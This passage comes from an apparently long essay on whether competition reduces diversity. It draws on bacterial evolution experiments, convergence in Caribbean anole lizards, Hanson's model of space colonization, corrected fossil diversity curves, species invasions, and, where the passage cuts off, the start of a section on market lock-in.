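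By the end, the average fitness relative to the ancestor was 1.42, as in the example above. Tenaillon and colleagues sequenced the genome of one bacterium from each population. Excluding one population with an unusually high mutation rate, they found an average of 11 mutations per genome. They then compared the populations in pairs.

| What the researchers compared | Average share in common |
|---|---|
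| Exact mutations | 2.6% |
| Genes with mutations | 20.2% |
| Operons (groups of neighbouring genes that cells switch on together) | 24.5% |
| Functional units, such as a group of proteins that work together | 31.5% |

The populations were therefore much more alike in what their mutations affected than in the mutations themselves. For example, 65 populations had a mutation in the gene *ybaL*. Some mutations changed a single letter of its DNA, while others deleted large parts of it. Many of them probably disabled the gene, which can happen in many ways. Once the gene is disabled, another mutation in it brings little further benefit, and none of the bacteria had two mutations in *ybaL*.

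Disabling a gene cannot account for all the variety, because many mutations affected the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, and the cell cannot survive without that enzyme. Tenaillon and colleagues estimated that the genes with more than three single-letter mutations contained at least 850 sites where a change could be beneficial. They had observed 400 such mutations, so even 115 populations had revealed only part of the range.

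The populations also tended to follow one of two broad routes. Every population had a mutation either in one of two genes for parts of that enzyme or in *rho*, a gene for a protein that ends the copying of DNA into RNA, but few had both. Different later mutations were useful on each route, yet bacteria that took different routes were equally fit on average. Selection for the same ability therefore led to at least two different solutions, although in separate flasks.

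The heat experiment is strong evidence about diversity between populations but almost none about diversity within them. One genome per population cannot show whether several lineages coexisted in the same flask. Equal fitness against the ancestor also does not guarantee that bacteria from the two routes would have coexisted if researchers had mixed them in one flask.

In Lenski's experiment, repeated mutations in the same genes made the twelve populations more alike in some respects, while most of them split into coexisting lineages. How much diversity this produced depends on what counts as a type. Suppose each of twelve flasks contained two lineages, one that grew quickly on glucose and one that switched quickly to acetate. An ecologist classifying them by how they fed would count two types in all, while a geneticist classifying them by their exact mutations would count 24. The broader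 debate about whether evolution would repeat itself if replayed often depends on the same choice.

### Beyond the laboratory

Cvijović and colleagues argued that the simplicity of laboratory experiments is a strength, because if coexisting types keep appearing even where researchers have tried to prevent them, they may be common elsewhere too. But the flasks have features that favour coexistence as well as features that hinder it. Lenski's daily cycle favours rapid growth early in the day and a quick switch to other food later, so there are two ways to succeed even though the researchers supply only one sugar. The researchers also provide fresh food every day and can restore a population from the freezer after an accident.

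Other microbes do not always split into coexisting clades as *E. coli* did. *Molecular Evolutionary Dynamics of Energy Limited Microorganisms* found no such split in any of the bacteria studied, which evolved for up to about 3,000 generations in well-mixed flasks with long gaps between transfers. That experiment may have been too short, since new clades in Lenski's flasks took about 16,000 generations to appear on average. Still, it shows that scarcity alone does not always produce diversity quickly.

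The presence of another species can also slow diversification. *Co‐Existence Slows Diversification in Experimental Populations of E. coli and P. fluorescens* (2025) compared the two species alone and together in tubes over eight weeks, with five populations for each arrangement. Each species might have occupied some of the habitats that the other would otherwise have evolved to use. An experiment that begins with a single strain leaves many such habitats empty, so it may overstate how readily an established community would produce new types.

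Lenski's bacteria also reproduce asexually, so when a beneficial mutation arises in one clade, the other can acquire it only if a similar mutation arises there too. Many bacteria in nature exchange genes, and according to *Distinguishing among evolutionary and ecological processes shaping microbiome dynamics* (2025), their evolution may have more in common with that of sexual organisms than laboratory experiments suggest. Gene exchange could spread a useful trait between lineages without one replacing the other, or it could reduce the differences between them.

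Experiments in mice have produced both lasting diversity and repeated takeovers. *Two modes of evolution shape bacterial strain diversity in the mammalian gut* tracked *E. coli* introduced into the gut. In mice without a resident strain of *E. coli*, the introduced bacteria split into ecologically distinct types that lasted for more than 6,000 generations. In mice where a resident strain survived, beneficial variants repeatedly swept through the introduced population, which also acquired genes from other bacteria. Because the resident strain could have supplied genes, occupied niches or done both, the comparison does not isolate the effect of gene exchange.

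## Do separated lineages become different or arrive at the same forms?

Lenski's twelve populations began with the same ancestor and have lived in identical conditions for less than forty years. Lineages on different islands or continents often begin with different ancestors and can stay apart for millions of years. Biologists disagree about whether these lineages evolve into different kinds of organism or the same kinds.

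In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that the course of evolution depends heavily on historical accidents. His main example was the Burgess Shale, a bed of fossils in Canada about 500 million years old, where many of the animals belong to groups that soon died out. Gould thought accidents, such as unpredictable environmental catastrophes, determined which groups survived. *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution* explains that a traditional biologist could instead assume that the losers were inferior and doomed. If the "tape of life" were rewound and replayed, Gould expected a very different result, and he doubted that anything like humans would appear even in a million replays.

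Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the same fossils, drew the opposite conclusion. According to *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, a study of fish in extreme habitats, he compared evolution to a drop of water that gravity pulls along a predictable path to the ocean. He argued that life on Earth offers a finite set of niches and physics allows only a few good designs for each. Lineages with different histories should therefore keep arriving at the same designs. Keeping groups apart is a way to get different kinds if Gould was right, but not if Conway Morris was, because each group would end up with much the same kinds as the others.

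Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) reviewed the evidence, including 51 laboratory studies, in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*. They noted that Gould sometimes used his metaphor to mean an exact replay from the same starting point, and sometimes a replay with a slight change at the start.

Experiments of the first kind usually give similar results, especially in overall fitness, but the outcome can still depend on a population's history. To find out why only one of Lenski's populations had evolved to feed on citrate, researchers replayed its evolution thousands of times, starting from samples frozen at 16 points in its history. The ability evolved again only in replays that began with bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, so some earlier mutation must have made it possible.

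Selection can erase the effects of a population's history. Researchers took one bacterium from each of twelve populations that had evolved separately on glucose for 2,000 generations, and used each to start three new populations on another sugar, maltose. At first, the new populations differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose, but their fitness converged within 1,000 generations. In other experiments, selection erased less of these effects when the populations had spent longer apart or had lived in more different environments.

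### Why lists of cases cannot settle the question

Conway Morris and others have compiled long lists of convergent species. Sabre teeth, for example, evolved at least five times among predatory mammals. Blount and colleagues objected that nobody knows how many lineages faced the same conditions and did not evolve sabre teeth. Five cases out of six lineages would make sabre teeth close to inevitable, while five out of 500 would be a rate of only 1%.

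One could make an equally impressive list of designs that evolved only once, including elephants, chameleons, octopuses and the platypus. New Zealand had no native land mammals except bats, and its animals came to include kiwis, flightless parrots, giant snails and a bat that spends part of its time on the ground. Blount and colleagues used New Zealand to argue against the idea that life on Earth-like planets would closely resemble life on Earth.

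The count also depends on what qualifies as convergence. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, fill the same niche by finding grubs inside wood and digging them out, but they do it with different anatomy. A woodpecker uses its beak and long tongue, while an aye-aye uses its teeth and a long, flexible finger.

Some resemblances are also accidental. Mahler, Ingram and colleagues, in *Testing for exceptional among-island convergence in Greater Antillean Anolis*, pointed out that a group with many species should produce many lookalikes by chance. Losos said in WashU's *Replaying the tape of life* that adding to the two lists is no longer useful, and that researchers should ask why convergence happens in some cases and not in others. One fairly clear factor is relatedness. Blount and colleagues found that close relatives evolve in similar ways more often than distant ones, partly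 because they share genes and ways of developing, and partly because they use their surroundings similarly.

### The same lizards on four islands

Studies of *Anolis* lizards avoid some of these problems, because researchers can compare whole communities on separate islands instead of picking striking pairs. Of the roughly 140 species on Caribbean islands, more than three quarters live on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. As many as 11 species live side by side on Cuba by using different parts of the habitat. Long-legged lizards sit near the base of tree trunks and jump down to chase insects, while slender ones with short legs creep along twigs. Other species live in grass, on trunks or in the canopy. Biologists usually recognise six such body forms.

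With few exceptions, the same lizard forms occur on all four islands. Each form might have evolved once and spread, or evolved separately on each island. Losos, Jackman and colleagues used DNA to tell these explanations apart in *Historical contingency and determinism in replicated adaptive radiations of island lizards* (1998). If each form had a single origin, lizards of the same form should be close relatives even on different islands. With two possible exceptions, they were not. The best family tree required at least 17 switches from one form to another, whereas single origins for six forms would require only five. Trees with 15 or 16 switches fitted the data about as well, but Losos and colleagues could rule out trees with fewer than 15.

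In *Exceptional Convergence on the Macroevolutionary Landscape in Island Lizard Radiations* (2013), Mahler, Ingram and colleagues later tested whether so many lookalikes could be a coincidence. According to Anole Annals' *Replaying The Tape Of Life* (2013), they measured how closely each species resembled its nearest match on another island, and found that the average match was much closer than chance would produce. They also estimated how often lineages had shifted towards the same body form, and again found more convergence than expected by chance. They concluded that entire faunas on the four islands had converged.

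The match is far from perfect. Jamaica has no grass-dwelling form, and Anole Annals' *World Congress Of Herpetology 7* (2012) notes that the larger islands have species that fit none of the standard forms. Mahler and colleagues found that an island's area affects how readily lineages evolve new forms. *A new, fast method to search for morphological convergence with shape data* found significant convergence in five of the six forms, but not in trunk lizards. *Plasticity and evolutionary convergence in the locomotor skeleton* examined the skeletons of 95 species and called the convergence "moderate, but consistent". In that study, three of the forms were distinct and the other three overlapped.

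Convergence in one set of traits also need not extend to others. Living on twigs favours short legs in anoles, but it apparently does not favour any particular colour of dewlap, the colourful throat fan they use for display. According to *Evolution of Anolis Lizard Dewlap Diversity*, species from the same kind of habitat did not have more similar dewlaps than chance would produce.

The islands therefore came to resemble one another while each stayed diverse. In an idealised version, each of four islands has six equally common species, one of each form, and no species lives on more than one island. Jost's formula then gives these effective numbers:

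| What counts as a type | Within each island | Between islands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Body form | 6 | 1 | 6 |

Separation quadruples the number of species here but adds no body forms. Competition between lizards that live in the same place keeps six forms on each island. Losos and colleagues found few cases in which the same form had evolved more than once on one island, probably because a lineage that already fills a niche keeps others out. A twig lizard can evolve easily on an island that has none, but seldom where another is already established. If the sea between the islands dried up, species of the same form would compete, and some would probably disappear.

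These lizards are a favourable case for Conway Morris because they are close relatives living in one region, on islands with similar habitats. Losos and Ricklefs (2009) observed that isolation has often given islands plants and animals unlike those anywhere else, as in New Zealand.

### When mixing eliminates types

Distance can also protect types within a single habitat if competitors interact only with their neighbours. In 2002 Benjamin Kerr and three colleagues tested this with three strains of *E. coli* that beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. One strain released a toxin that killed the second, sensitive strain but not the third, which was resistant. Resistance slowed growth, but making the toxin slowed it more. The sensitive strain therefore outgrew the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrew the toxin producer.

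Kerr's team grew all three strains together in shaken flasks and on the surface of plates. Every 24 hours they moved some of the bacteria to fresh food. To copy a plate without disturbing its layout, they pressed it onto velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet. In the flasks, the sensitive strain and the toxin producer fell below detectable levels within a week, leaving only the resistant strain. On the plates, all three remained abundant for the whole week, or about 66 generations.

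To check that mixing was responsible, rather than the difference between liquid and solid food, the team pressed some plates onto the velvet several times at different angles. This scrambled the layout, and the result was similar to that in the flasks.

In a mixed population, toxin producers can kill sensitive cells everywhere. That removes the only strain that can outgrow the resistant cells, which then displace the toxin producers. On an undisturbed plate, each strain forms patches that advance into one neighbour and retreat from the other, so a strain can lose ground in one place without dying out. The experiment was short because new resistant mutants began to appear. In the team's simulations, the three strains could coexist for far longer, but only if toxin production and resistance reduced fitness neither too much nor too little.

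Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games*, calculated how much individuals can move before such a system loses its diversity. In their simulations, three types that each beat one of the others in a cycle formed rotating spirals, which grew wider as individuals moved faster. Once the spirals outgrew the available space, two of the types died out. With equal rates of killing and reproduction, this happened when an individual explored more than about 0.045% of the total area in one generation. Doubling a habitat's length and width therefore quadruples the area an individual can explore per generation before types die out.

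For *E. coli* on a 10-centimetre plate, the mobility limit is about 500 square micrometres a second. The bacteria can exceed 1,000 in very soft gel, so Reichenbach and colleagues predicted that they would lose their diversity there. The three types in the model were equally strong, so when higher mobility reduced the population to one type, chance rather than efficiency determined which one remained.

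Local competition protects diversity much less when one type beats all the others. If a superior type advances by a kilometre a year at every border, an inferior type holding a region 1,000 kilometres wide lasts at most a thousand years. To survive, the inferior type needs a barrier that its rival can't cross, or another competitor that holds the rival back.

### Who leads an expansion?

When a population spreads into empty territory, its edge can lose diversity even if no type has an advantage. In *Genetic drift at expanding frontiers promotes gene segregation* (2008), Hallatschek, Hersen and colleagues mixed two strains of *E. coli* that differed only in the colour of a fluorescent protein. They placed a drop containing about a million cells on a plate and watched the colony grow for four days. The centre kept its fine mixture of colours, but the edge soon split into single-coloured sectors.

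Only cells within about 70 micrometres of the edge could leave descendants on new ground. The outer colony therefore had few founders, although the colony was large, and chance had much more influence than in a shaken tube. The boundaries between sectors wandered as the colony grew. When two boundaries met, the sector between them lost contact with the edge and stopped spreading. In a colony that started with 5% of one colour, only two patches of that colour reached the final edge. Cells from the successful sectors grew no faster than their ancestors.

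A circular colony keeps some of its sectors because its edge lengthens as it grows, eventually carrying the boundaries apart faster than they wander. A straight front doesn't lengthen, so a single colour should eventually occupy all of it. Hallatschek and colleagues estimated that the number of surviving sectors in a circular colony grows as the radius of the original patch to the power 0.35, so a patch ten times as wide would leave only about 2.2 times as many sectors. The number of founding cells matters much less than the width of the patch.

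The expansion turned a fine mixture into large blocks of one type each. The whole plate would still contain both colours, but most neighbourhoods at the edge would contain only one. Chance can also carry harmful traits forward because, as Hallatschek and Nelson (2008) argued in *Life at the front of an expanding population*, selection against harmful mutations is weaker at an advancing front.

If types differ in speed, the faster ones also collect at the front of an expansion. Cane toads have spread across northern Australia since people released them in Queensland in 1935. In 2006 Ben Phillips and colleagues reported that toads with longer legs moved faster and reached new areas first, and that toads at the front had longer legs than those in older populations. The invasion had sped up about fivefold. The fastest toads arrive together and breed with one another, so their offspring tend to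 be fast too, even if speed brings no advantage in settled areas.

The economist Robin Hanson applied similar reasoning to space. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998), colonists send out "seeds" that settle at distant "oases", such as stars, grow there and launch seeds of their own. Suppose a colony launches N seeds and needs to launch A of them for one to survive the trip. It then founds N/A new colonies on average. If each seed travels a distance x at speed v after the colony has grown for a time s, and if stopping takes no time, the lineage advances at an average speed of

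x / (s + x/v).

A hop of 10 light years at 90% of the speed of light lasts about 11 years. A lineage that stays 20 years at each stop therefore advances at an average of 32% of the speed of light, while one that stays 40 years advances at 20%. The first lineage gets 10,000 light years out about 20,000 years before the second, and everything new it reaches is unclaimed.

Hanson argued that the leading lineages must travel at the highest average speed they can sustain. If colonies at the front founded more than one successor each, some could give up part of that growth to move faster, and their descendants would become the new front. This continues until only one seed from each colony survives on average. A lineage that spent resources on anything that didn't help it keep up would fall behind.

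The conclusion depends on Hanson's stated assumptions that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies are free to act on those values, and that the process runs long enough for selection to work. He also assumed that nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, so whoever arrives first keeps them. In a later chapter, Hanson (2008) wrote that the mix of colonists would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

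### Would the distance between stars protect variety?

Hanson's argument concerns the leading colonists, who may differ from those who come later. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested to him that the pressure for speed might be largely confined to the borders of settled regions. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson doubted that the interiors would escape it for long. But in his paper he allowed that slower waves of colonists, with very different preferences, might follow the first wave and live on resources that grow too slowly to interest the earlier colonists. He called his neglect of these later waves perhaps the paper's most serious omission. Fast and slow colonists would then have different niches, much like the bacteria that specialise in glucose and acetate.

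Selection at the front also needs many generations. Crossing 100,000 light years in hops of 10 light years takes 10,000 generations, enough for even a slight advantage in speed to become overwhelming. But *Space races* notes that long-range colonization involves few generations, so competition might favour other strategies. *Relativistic Colonization* reports an argument that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy, where each probe could copy itself and send copies to every star. Colonization would then take two rounds of launches, and a type with a 1% advantage per round would gain only about 2% on its rivals.

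With so little selection on the way, the variety among the first settlers would depend mostly on who launched the probes. If one group launched them all, each galaxy could begin with the same design, and distance would not make the settlers different. If a thousand groups with different aims each launched some, their differences could survive the journey. With Hanson's many short hops, by contrast, even a varied group of founders could produce leaders who all behave alike.

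After settlement, distance would slow any later takeover. A type that won in one system would need years to reach the next, and a message carrying its design would take 100,000 years to cross a galaxy the size of ours. If software agents replaced one another every year, distant populations could evolve separately for 100,000 generations before the message arrived. They might still grow alike, because settlers from a common source, adapting to similar stars under the same physics, would resemble the Caribbean lizards more than New Zealand's birds. The number of types each system kept would then depend on its niches.

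## Has competition reduced the diversity of life over geological time?

Studies of islands show which forms evolution repeats, but fossils cover far more time and can show how many types existed at once. Animals have competed for food and space for more than 500 million years. If competition always reduced many types to a few, the number of types should have fallen unless new ones appeared fast enough to replace those that were lost. Most long-term studies count genera (groups of closely related species) of sea animals without backbones, because shells and skeletons preserve well on the seabed.

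The palaeontologist Jack Sepkoski compiled the first and last known appearance of each marine family, and later of each genus. His counts of both rise quickly at first, stay roughly level for about 200 million years, and drop in the mass extinction that ended the Permian period 252 million years ago. After that they climb almost without a break. His count of recent genera is about 3.5 times the typical count 400 million years ago.

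### Why raw counts mislead

Suppose two periods each had 100 equally common genera. If palaeontologists have 100 specimens from the first period and 1,000 from the second, they should expect to find 63 genera in the first and all 100 in the second. The raw counts would show a rise of nearly 60% even though the number of genera had not changed. Collectors also know today's animals much better than extinct ones. If a living genus has left a single fossil, 80 million years old, Sepkoski's method counts it in every interval since then, but it counts an extinct genus only up to its last fossil. Palaeontologists call this bias the "Pull of the Recent".

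In *Phanerozoic Trends in the Global Diversity of Marine Invertebrates*, Alroy, Aberhan and colleagues (2008) tried to remove both biases. They used records of 18,702 genera from 44,446 collections in the Paleobiology Database, which lists the fossils found at each site. They divided the past into 48 intervals of about 11 million years. From each interval they drew collections at random until they had 16,200 specimens, counted the genera in that sample, and repeated the draw 20 times. They also left out samples from loose sediment, which yields small and fragile shells more easily than rock does and is rare in deposits more than 66 million years old.

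Most of the long rise disappears in the corrected curve. Its latest interval has 1.74 times as many genera as the median interval of the Palaeozoic, the era that ended with the Permian, and only 14% more than the peak in the early and middle Palaeozoic. When Alroy and colleagues counted their own data the old way, they got a 3.7-fold rise, slightly more than Sepkoski's. The counting method therefore explains most of the difference between the two curves.

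Sampling a fixed number of specimens also understates the difference in diversity between periods. A sample of 100 specimens should contain 63 genera if there are 100 equally common ones, and 89 if there are 400, so a fourfold difference shrinks to a factor of 1.4. A larger sample reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Many later studies instead sample until the genera found account for a fixed share of all individuals, such as 90%. In the example, that means finding 90 genera in one period and 360 in the other, which preserves the fourfold difference.

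### Local, regional and global diversity

Even a fair count covers only the places where fossils have been found. *Global Phanerozoic biodiversity* tested how much this matters by repeatedly sampling modern records of sea life in the pattern of locations that fossil collectors had covered for each period. Modern diversity was the same in every trial, yet the changing locations reproduced a significant part of the rises and falls in the fossil curve. True global diversity could therefore have been fairly constant.

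*The spatial structure of Phanerozoic marine animal diversity* (Close, Benson and colleagues, 2020) compared regions of similar size instead of trying to estimate global diversity. Diversity varied about as much between regions at any one time as it did over time. The extent of reefs explained much of this variation, and little of it came from a sustained long-term rise in diversity.

Close, Benson and colleagues (2025), in *Reefal regions were biodiversity hotspots throughout the Phanerozoic*, divided the globe into cells with centres about 1,000 kilometres apart and compared those with fossil reefs to those without. Regions with reefs were two to three times as diverse on average. Their diversity had probably reached modern levels by the Ordovician period, more than 440 million years ago, and showed no sustained rise or fall afterwards. Other regions became about twice as diverse after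 the extinction that killed the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago. But much of that increase came from snails and their relatives, many of them tiny, and the increase was much smaller when the researchers used only fossils from solid rock.

Land animals show a similar pattern. *The apparent exponential radiation of Phanerozoic land vertebrates is an artefact* attributes between one third and two thirds of the changes in "global" diversity curves to changes in the area that fossil sites cover, and concludes that a true global curve almost certainly cannot be produced yet. According to *Controlling for the species-area effect supports constrained long-term Mesozoic terrestrial vertebrate diversification*, earlier work that corrected for uneven sampling found that the number of land vertebrate species at most doubled over about 190 million years, and even that may be an overestimate.

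Even if diversity in every region stayed at the same level, global diversity could have changed a great deal as continents joined and separated, because the total also depends on how many genera the regions share. Flannery-Sutherland, Silvestro and Benton (2022), in *Global diversity dynamics in the fossil record are regionally heterogeneous*, describe the global pattern as a mosaic of regional trends.

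### Is there a ceiling?

In 2015 two pairs of biologists debated why diversity might stay level. Daniel Rabosky and Allen Hurlbert argued that ecological limits largely determine how many species a continent holds. In their view, a continent's resources can support only so many individuals, so adding species makes the average population smaller and more likely to die out. Harmon and Harrison (2015), in *Species Diversity Is Dynamic and Unbounded at Local and Continental Scales*, replied that continents are far from any such limit and are almost always open to new species.

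A simple model shows what a ceiling requires. Let S be the number of species, λ the rate at which each gives rise to new ones, and μ the rate at which each dies out. Then

dS/dt = S(λ − μ).

Suppose each species has an extinction rate (μ) of 0.1 per million years and a speciation rate (λ) of 0.3 minus 0.001 for every species present. Growth stops at 200 species, where λ has fallen to 0.1 and about 20 species appear and 20 disappear every million years. But if λ stops falling at 0.15, diversity keeps growing by 5% per million years. Harmon and Harrison therefore argued that a slowdown is not enough to show that diversity has a limit, because growth slows in many groups without stopping.

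One view holds that the number of species is limited, so competition makes new species replace old ones while the total stays about the same. The opposing view holds that competition is too weak or too local to control the total, so a new species usually adds to it. Neither view predicts that competition will reduce a continent to a few types.

The corrected fossil curve gives the limits view some support. The end-Permian extinction eliminated 78% of marine genera, yet the interval after it had only 32% fewer genera than the interval before it, so new genera must have appeared very quickly in the emptied seas. Alroy and colleagues noted that some changes between neighbouring intervals were almost as large as the net increase over nearly half a billion years. If nothing restrained growth, bursts of that size should have produced a much larger total increase. On land, *Limits to species richness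 in terrestrial communities* (2019) compares local samples of trees and ten groups of animals with the regions around them. In most groups, local richness levels off as regional richness rises, as expected if interactions between species limit it.

However, a fairly flat diversity curve does not prove that diversity has a ceiling. If diversity grows by 1% per million years, it multiplies by 2.7 in 100 million years. A mass extinction that then removes 63% of genera, as the one at the end of the Triassic did, brings it back to where it started. Over many such cycles, diversity would look level even without a limit or competition. Benton and Emerson (2007), in *How Did Life Become So Diverse?*, doubted that ecological controls could act worldwide and thought life had too much unexplored space for a simple equilibrium.

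A more recent reconstruction also contradicts the idea that the oceans filled up with species. Pedro Cermeño and colleagues modelled how marine diversity grew in each region as the continents moved. They simulated sea temperature and food supply, and imposed mass extinctions taken from earlier fossil curves (OBIS, 2022). In their best model, less than 2% of the flooded continental area ever came close to saturation. They attributed the later rise in global diversity to a few hotspots where species accumulated over long stable periods. This result depends on the fossil curves the model was built to match, so it can't show which curve is right.

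Storch and Okie (2019), in *The carrying capacity for species richness*, proposed a middle position, in which the "ceiling" is a level that diversity tends to return to and that can change with conditions. Harmon and Harrison had objected to moving limits of this kind. If every change in diversity counts as a change in the limit, no diversity curve can contradict the theory. The theory is testable only if something else, such as food supply, determines the limit in advance.

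### Did better competitors replace weaker ones?

Total diversity could stay level even if one large group replaced another. For over a century, the standard example was the brachiopods, two-shelled animals that filter food from seawater much as clams do. Brachiopods dominated many Palaeozoic seabeds, and clams dominate today. Clams seemed to be better designed and to have gradually pushed brachiopods out.

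Gould and Calloway (1980), in *Clams and brachiopods*, plotted the two groups separately before and after the end-Permian extinction. Within each phase, the numbers of clam and brachiopod genera tended to rise and fall together. If clams had gained at the expense of brachiopods, one would expect brachiopod numbers to fall as clam numbers rose. The extinction affected brachiopods much more severely and changed the numbers from which each group started. Afterwards clams increased while brachiopods maintained their numbers. Gould and Calloway argued that clams had not gradually displaced brachiopods through competition.

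Two groups can rise and fall together simply because some periods left more rock. Liow, in *Revisiting the bivalve and brachiopod saga using new tools and data*, presented work with Trond Reitan and Paul Harnik that dealt with this by a method ecologists use to count wild animals. Suppose a genus turns up in one interval, is missing from the next two, and reappears in the fourth. It must have survived all three steps while escaping collectors twice. If its chance of surviving each step is 0.9 and its chance of being found is 0.4, this record has a probability of

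0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4 ≈ 0.10.

Fitting such probabilities to many genera separates real extinctions from gaps in the record. The team then tested whether changes in one group came before changes in the other. When more clams died out, more new brachiopod genera appeared. Five environmental factors, including climate and sea level, had no detectable effect on either group. Liow concluded that clams had suppressed the evolution of new brachiopods.

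*Bayesian analyses indicate bivalves did not drive the downfall of brachiopods* (Guo, Flannery-Sutherland and colleagues, 2023) reaches a different conclusion using revised records from the Permian to the Jurassic. Brachiopods died out at almost twice the rate of clams in the end-Permian extinction and lost several whole orders. High ocean temperatures afterwards also affected the two groups differently. But the surviving orders diversified again and regained their Permian number of genera by the middle to late Jurassic, even though clams were already abundant.

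These findings conflict less than they seem to. Guo and colleagues looked for the causes of a single event, the brachiopod collapse that gave clams the lead, while Liow's team looked for clams' influence on brachiopods over nearly 500 million years. Clams could have slowed the appearance of new brachiopods without causing that collapse. Competition did not eliminate the brachiopods in either account, and several hundred species survive today.

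Bryozoans offer a better test, because their fossils record individual contests. These tiny animals live in colonies that spread over shells and rocks, and when two colonies meet, one often grows over the other. In 1995 Frank McKinney reported that in encounters between the two main groups, cheilostomes had overgrown cyclostomes about two thirds of the time for 100 million years. Over the same period, cheilostomes went from a minor group to the more diverse of the two. In 2000 Sepkoski, McKinney and Scott Lidgard reproduced this change with a model of competition between the groups, interrupted by the extinction 66 million years ago.

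Lidgard and three other colleagues reexamined the case in 2021 using about 40,000 fossil records. They found that the rates at which genera appeared and died out in the two groups influenced each other in a complicated feedback. But these rates had no detectable causal link to the changing proportions of the two groups within local communities. One would expect such a link if winning contests on individual shells had driven the worldwide change. Cyclostomes have also survived a hundred million years of losing most contests, probably in part because new surfaces to settle on keep appearing.

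### When separated faunas meet

About three million years ago, the land bridge of Panama joined North and South America and brought together mammals that had evolved mostly apart. Llamas, cats and bears went south, and armadillos, ground sloths and porcupines went north. In 1982, Larry Marshall and three colleagues, including Sepkoski, counted 32 families of land mammals in South America before the exchange, 39 after it began, and 35 in recent times. North America had a similar rise and fall. This pattern is what one would expect if newcomers first added to the residents and extinctions then brought the total down towards an equilibrium.

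The exchange was uneven. At first, 24 northern genera entered South America and 12 southern genera went north, a difference Marshall's team could explain by the larger number of northern genera available to migrate. But northern mammals then produced many new genera in the south, and about half of South America's mammal genera now descend from northern immigrants. Many people took this as proof that northern mammals were better competitors. Juan Carrillo and colleagues found in 2020 that mammals of southern origin had suffered much higher extinction, which also left fewer of them to spread north. Competition could explain those extinctions, but so could predation by the newcomers or a changing climate. The large predatory relatives of marsupials were supposedly outcompeted, but Francisco Prevosti and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that most had died out before comparable northern predators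 arrived.

The same strip of land had the opposite effect in the sea. It separated Caribbean populations of shrimp, fish and other animals from those in the Pacific, and many of these evolved into separate species.

People have since carried thousands of species across much wider barriers. Harmon and Harrison cite California, which has gained more than 1,000 wild plant species in two centuries and lost 28 native ones. Dov Sax and Steven Gaines found a similar imbalance on oceanic islands, where the number of plant species has roughly doubled. New Zealand, which had about 2,000 native plant species, has gained about as many foreign ones and lost only a handful of natives. Among birds, arrivals only roughly balanced extinctions on many islands, and people and introduced predators caused many of the losses. A group of invasion biologists that included Sax concluded in 2007 that competition,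 unlike predation, seldom causes global extinction. The few competing invaders that had eliminated natives had nearly always done so within areas of a square metre or less.

These gains can accompany a loss of diversity elsewhere. Imagine ten islands, each with 100 plant species found nowhere else. Settlers bring the same 100 mainland species to every island, and each island loses five natives.

| | Before | After |
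|---|---|---|
| Species on each island | 100 | 195 |
| Species on all ten islands | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Species on the islands and mainland together | 1,100 | 1,050 |
| Share of one island's species also found on another | 0% | 51% |

Each island now has nearly twice as many species, the islands as a group have slightly more, and the world has fewer. The islands have also become much more alike, which ecologists call biotic homogenization. Unlike the convergence of Caribbean lizards, this homogenization happens because the same species live in more places.

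The low number of plant extinctions may also be temporary. A tree with a generation time of 50 years has had only four generations in two centuries, far too few for a modest competitive disadvantage to eliminate it. Sax and Gaines raised the possibility that some island plants are slowly heading for extinction. Biologists also disagree about the local trend outside such well-studied floras. Two worldwide reviews found no consistent decline in the number of species at individual sites, but Cardinale, Gonzalez and colleagues describe how other researchers dispute whether the available sites and records are representative of the planet.

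### Why no worldwide collapse?

None of the corrected curves shows marine animals dwindling to a few types through competition. The steepest falls in diversity coincide with mass extinctions, which palaeontologists mostly attribute to volcanic eruptions, changes in climate and ocean chemistry, and, 66 million years ago, an asteroid. The surviving genera also did not come to dominate their communities more strongly. Alroy and colleagues estimated that 200 specimens from one site would typically contain about 11 genera near the end of the Ordovician and 19 in the past few million years. This means that the most common genera now make up a smaller share of the community, or more genera live together, or both.

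Genera are a coarse measure, though, because a genus survives as long as one of its species does. A count of genera can therefore miss heavy losses of species. Soft-bodied animals rarely leave fossils. An 11-million-year interval is also long enough for one species to exclude another and for new species to evolve in its place, so the count can miss that loss too. The record can rule out a lasting worldwide collapse among animals with hard parts, but it shows little about how often competition reduced diversity in a single bay.

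New ways of living probably offset some of the losses. Clams, for example, increasingly lived buried in the sediment, where most brachiopods could not live. UConn Today's *Paleontologists Discover Why the Oceans are So Diverse* describes research by Matthew Knope and colleagues, which found that groups of sea animals whose members lived in many different ways have more genera today because they lost fewer in mass extinctions, not because they produced new ones especially fast. Some groups with less varied habits had more genera early on but fell behind. Different niches thus protected a group against disasters as well as allowing its members to coexist.

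Geography also affected total diversity. Diversity in the corrected global curve was low when the continents were joining to form Pangaea, yet local communities stayed fairly even. Alroy and colleagues suggested that diversity fell because distant regions shared more of their animals. When Pangaea later broke up, its separate coasts could again support different animals. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the geologist Shanan Peters expects this process to reverse. Marine diversity has been declining for a few million years, India has already collided with Asia, and Africa's movement towards Europe will eventually close the Mediterranean.

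## Do markets end with a few winners or with many kinds of firm?

Fossils seldom show why one group of animals gained on another, but economists have better records of firms. They usually can't observe each firm's prices, but where they can, they can separate the effects of efficiency and demand on a firm's survival. They have found some markets where nearly everyone ends up with the same technology, and others where firms of very unequal efficiency keep competing.

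### How a small lead can decide a market

In 1890 Alfred Marshall speculated that if several firms all had increasing returns, so that each gained an advantage as it grew, the market would go to whichever one "first gets a good start". Standard theory gave no way to predict which firm that would be. The economist W. Brian Arthur dealt with this problem in the 1980s by letting small random events decide the outcome, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*. His 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, contains an early version of his model, and *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) contains the best-known version.

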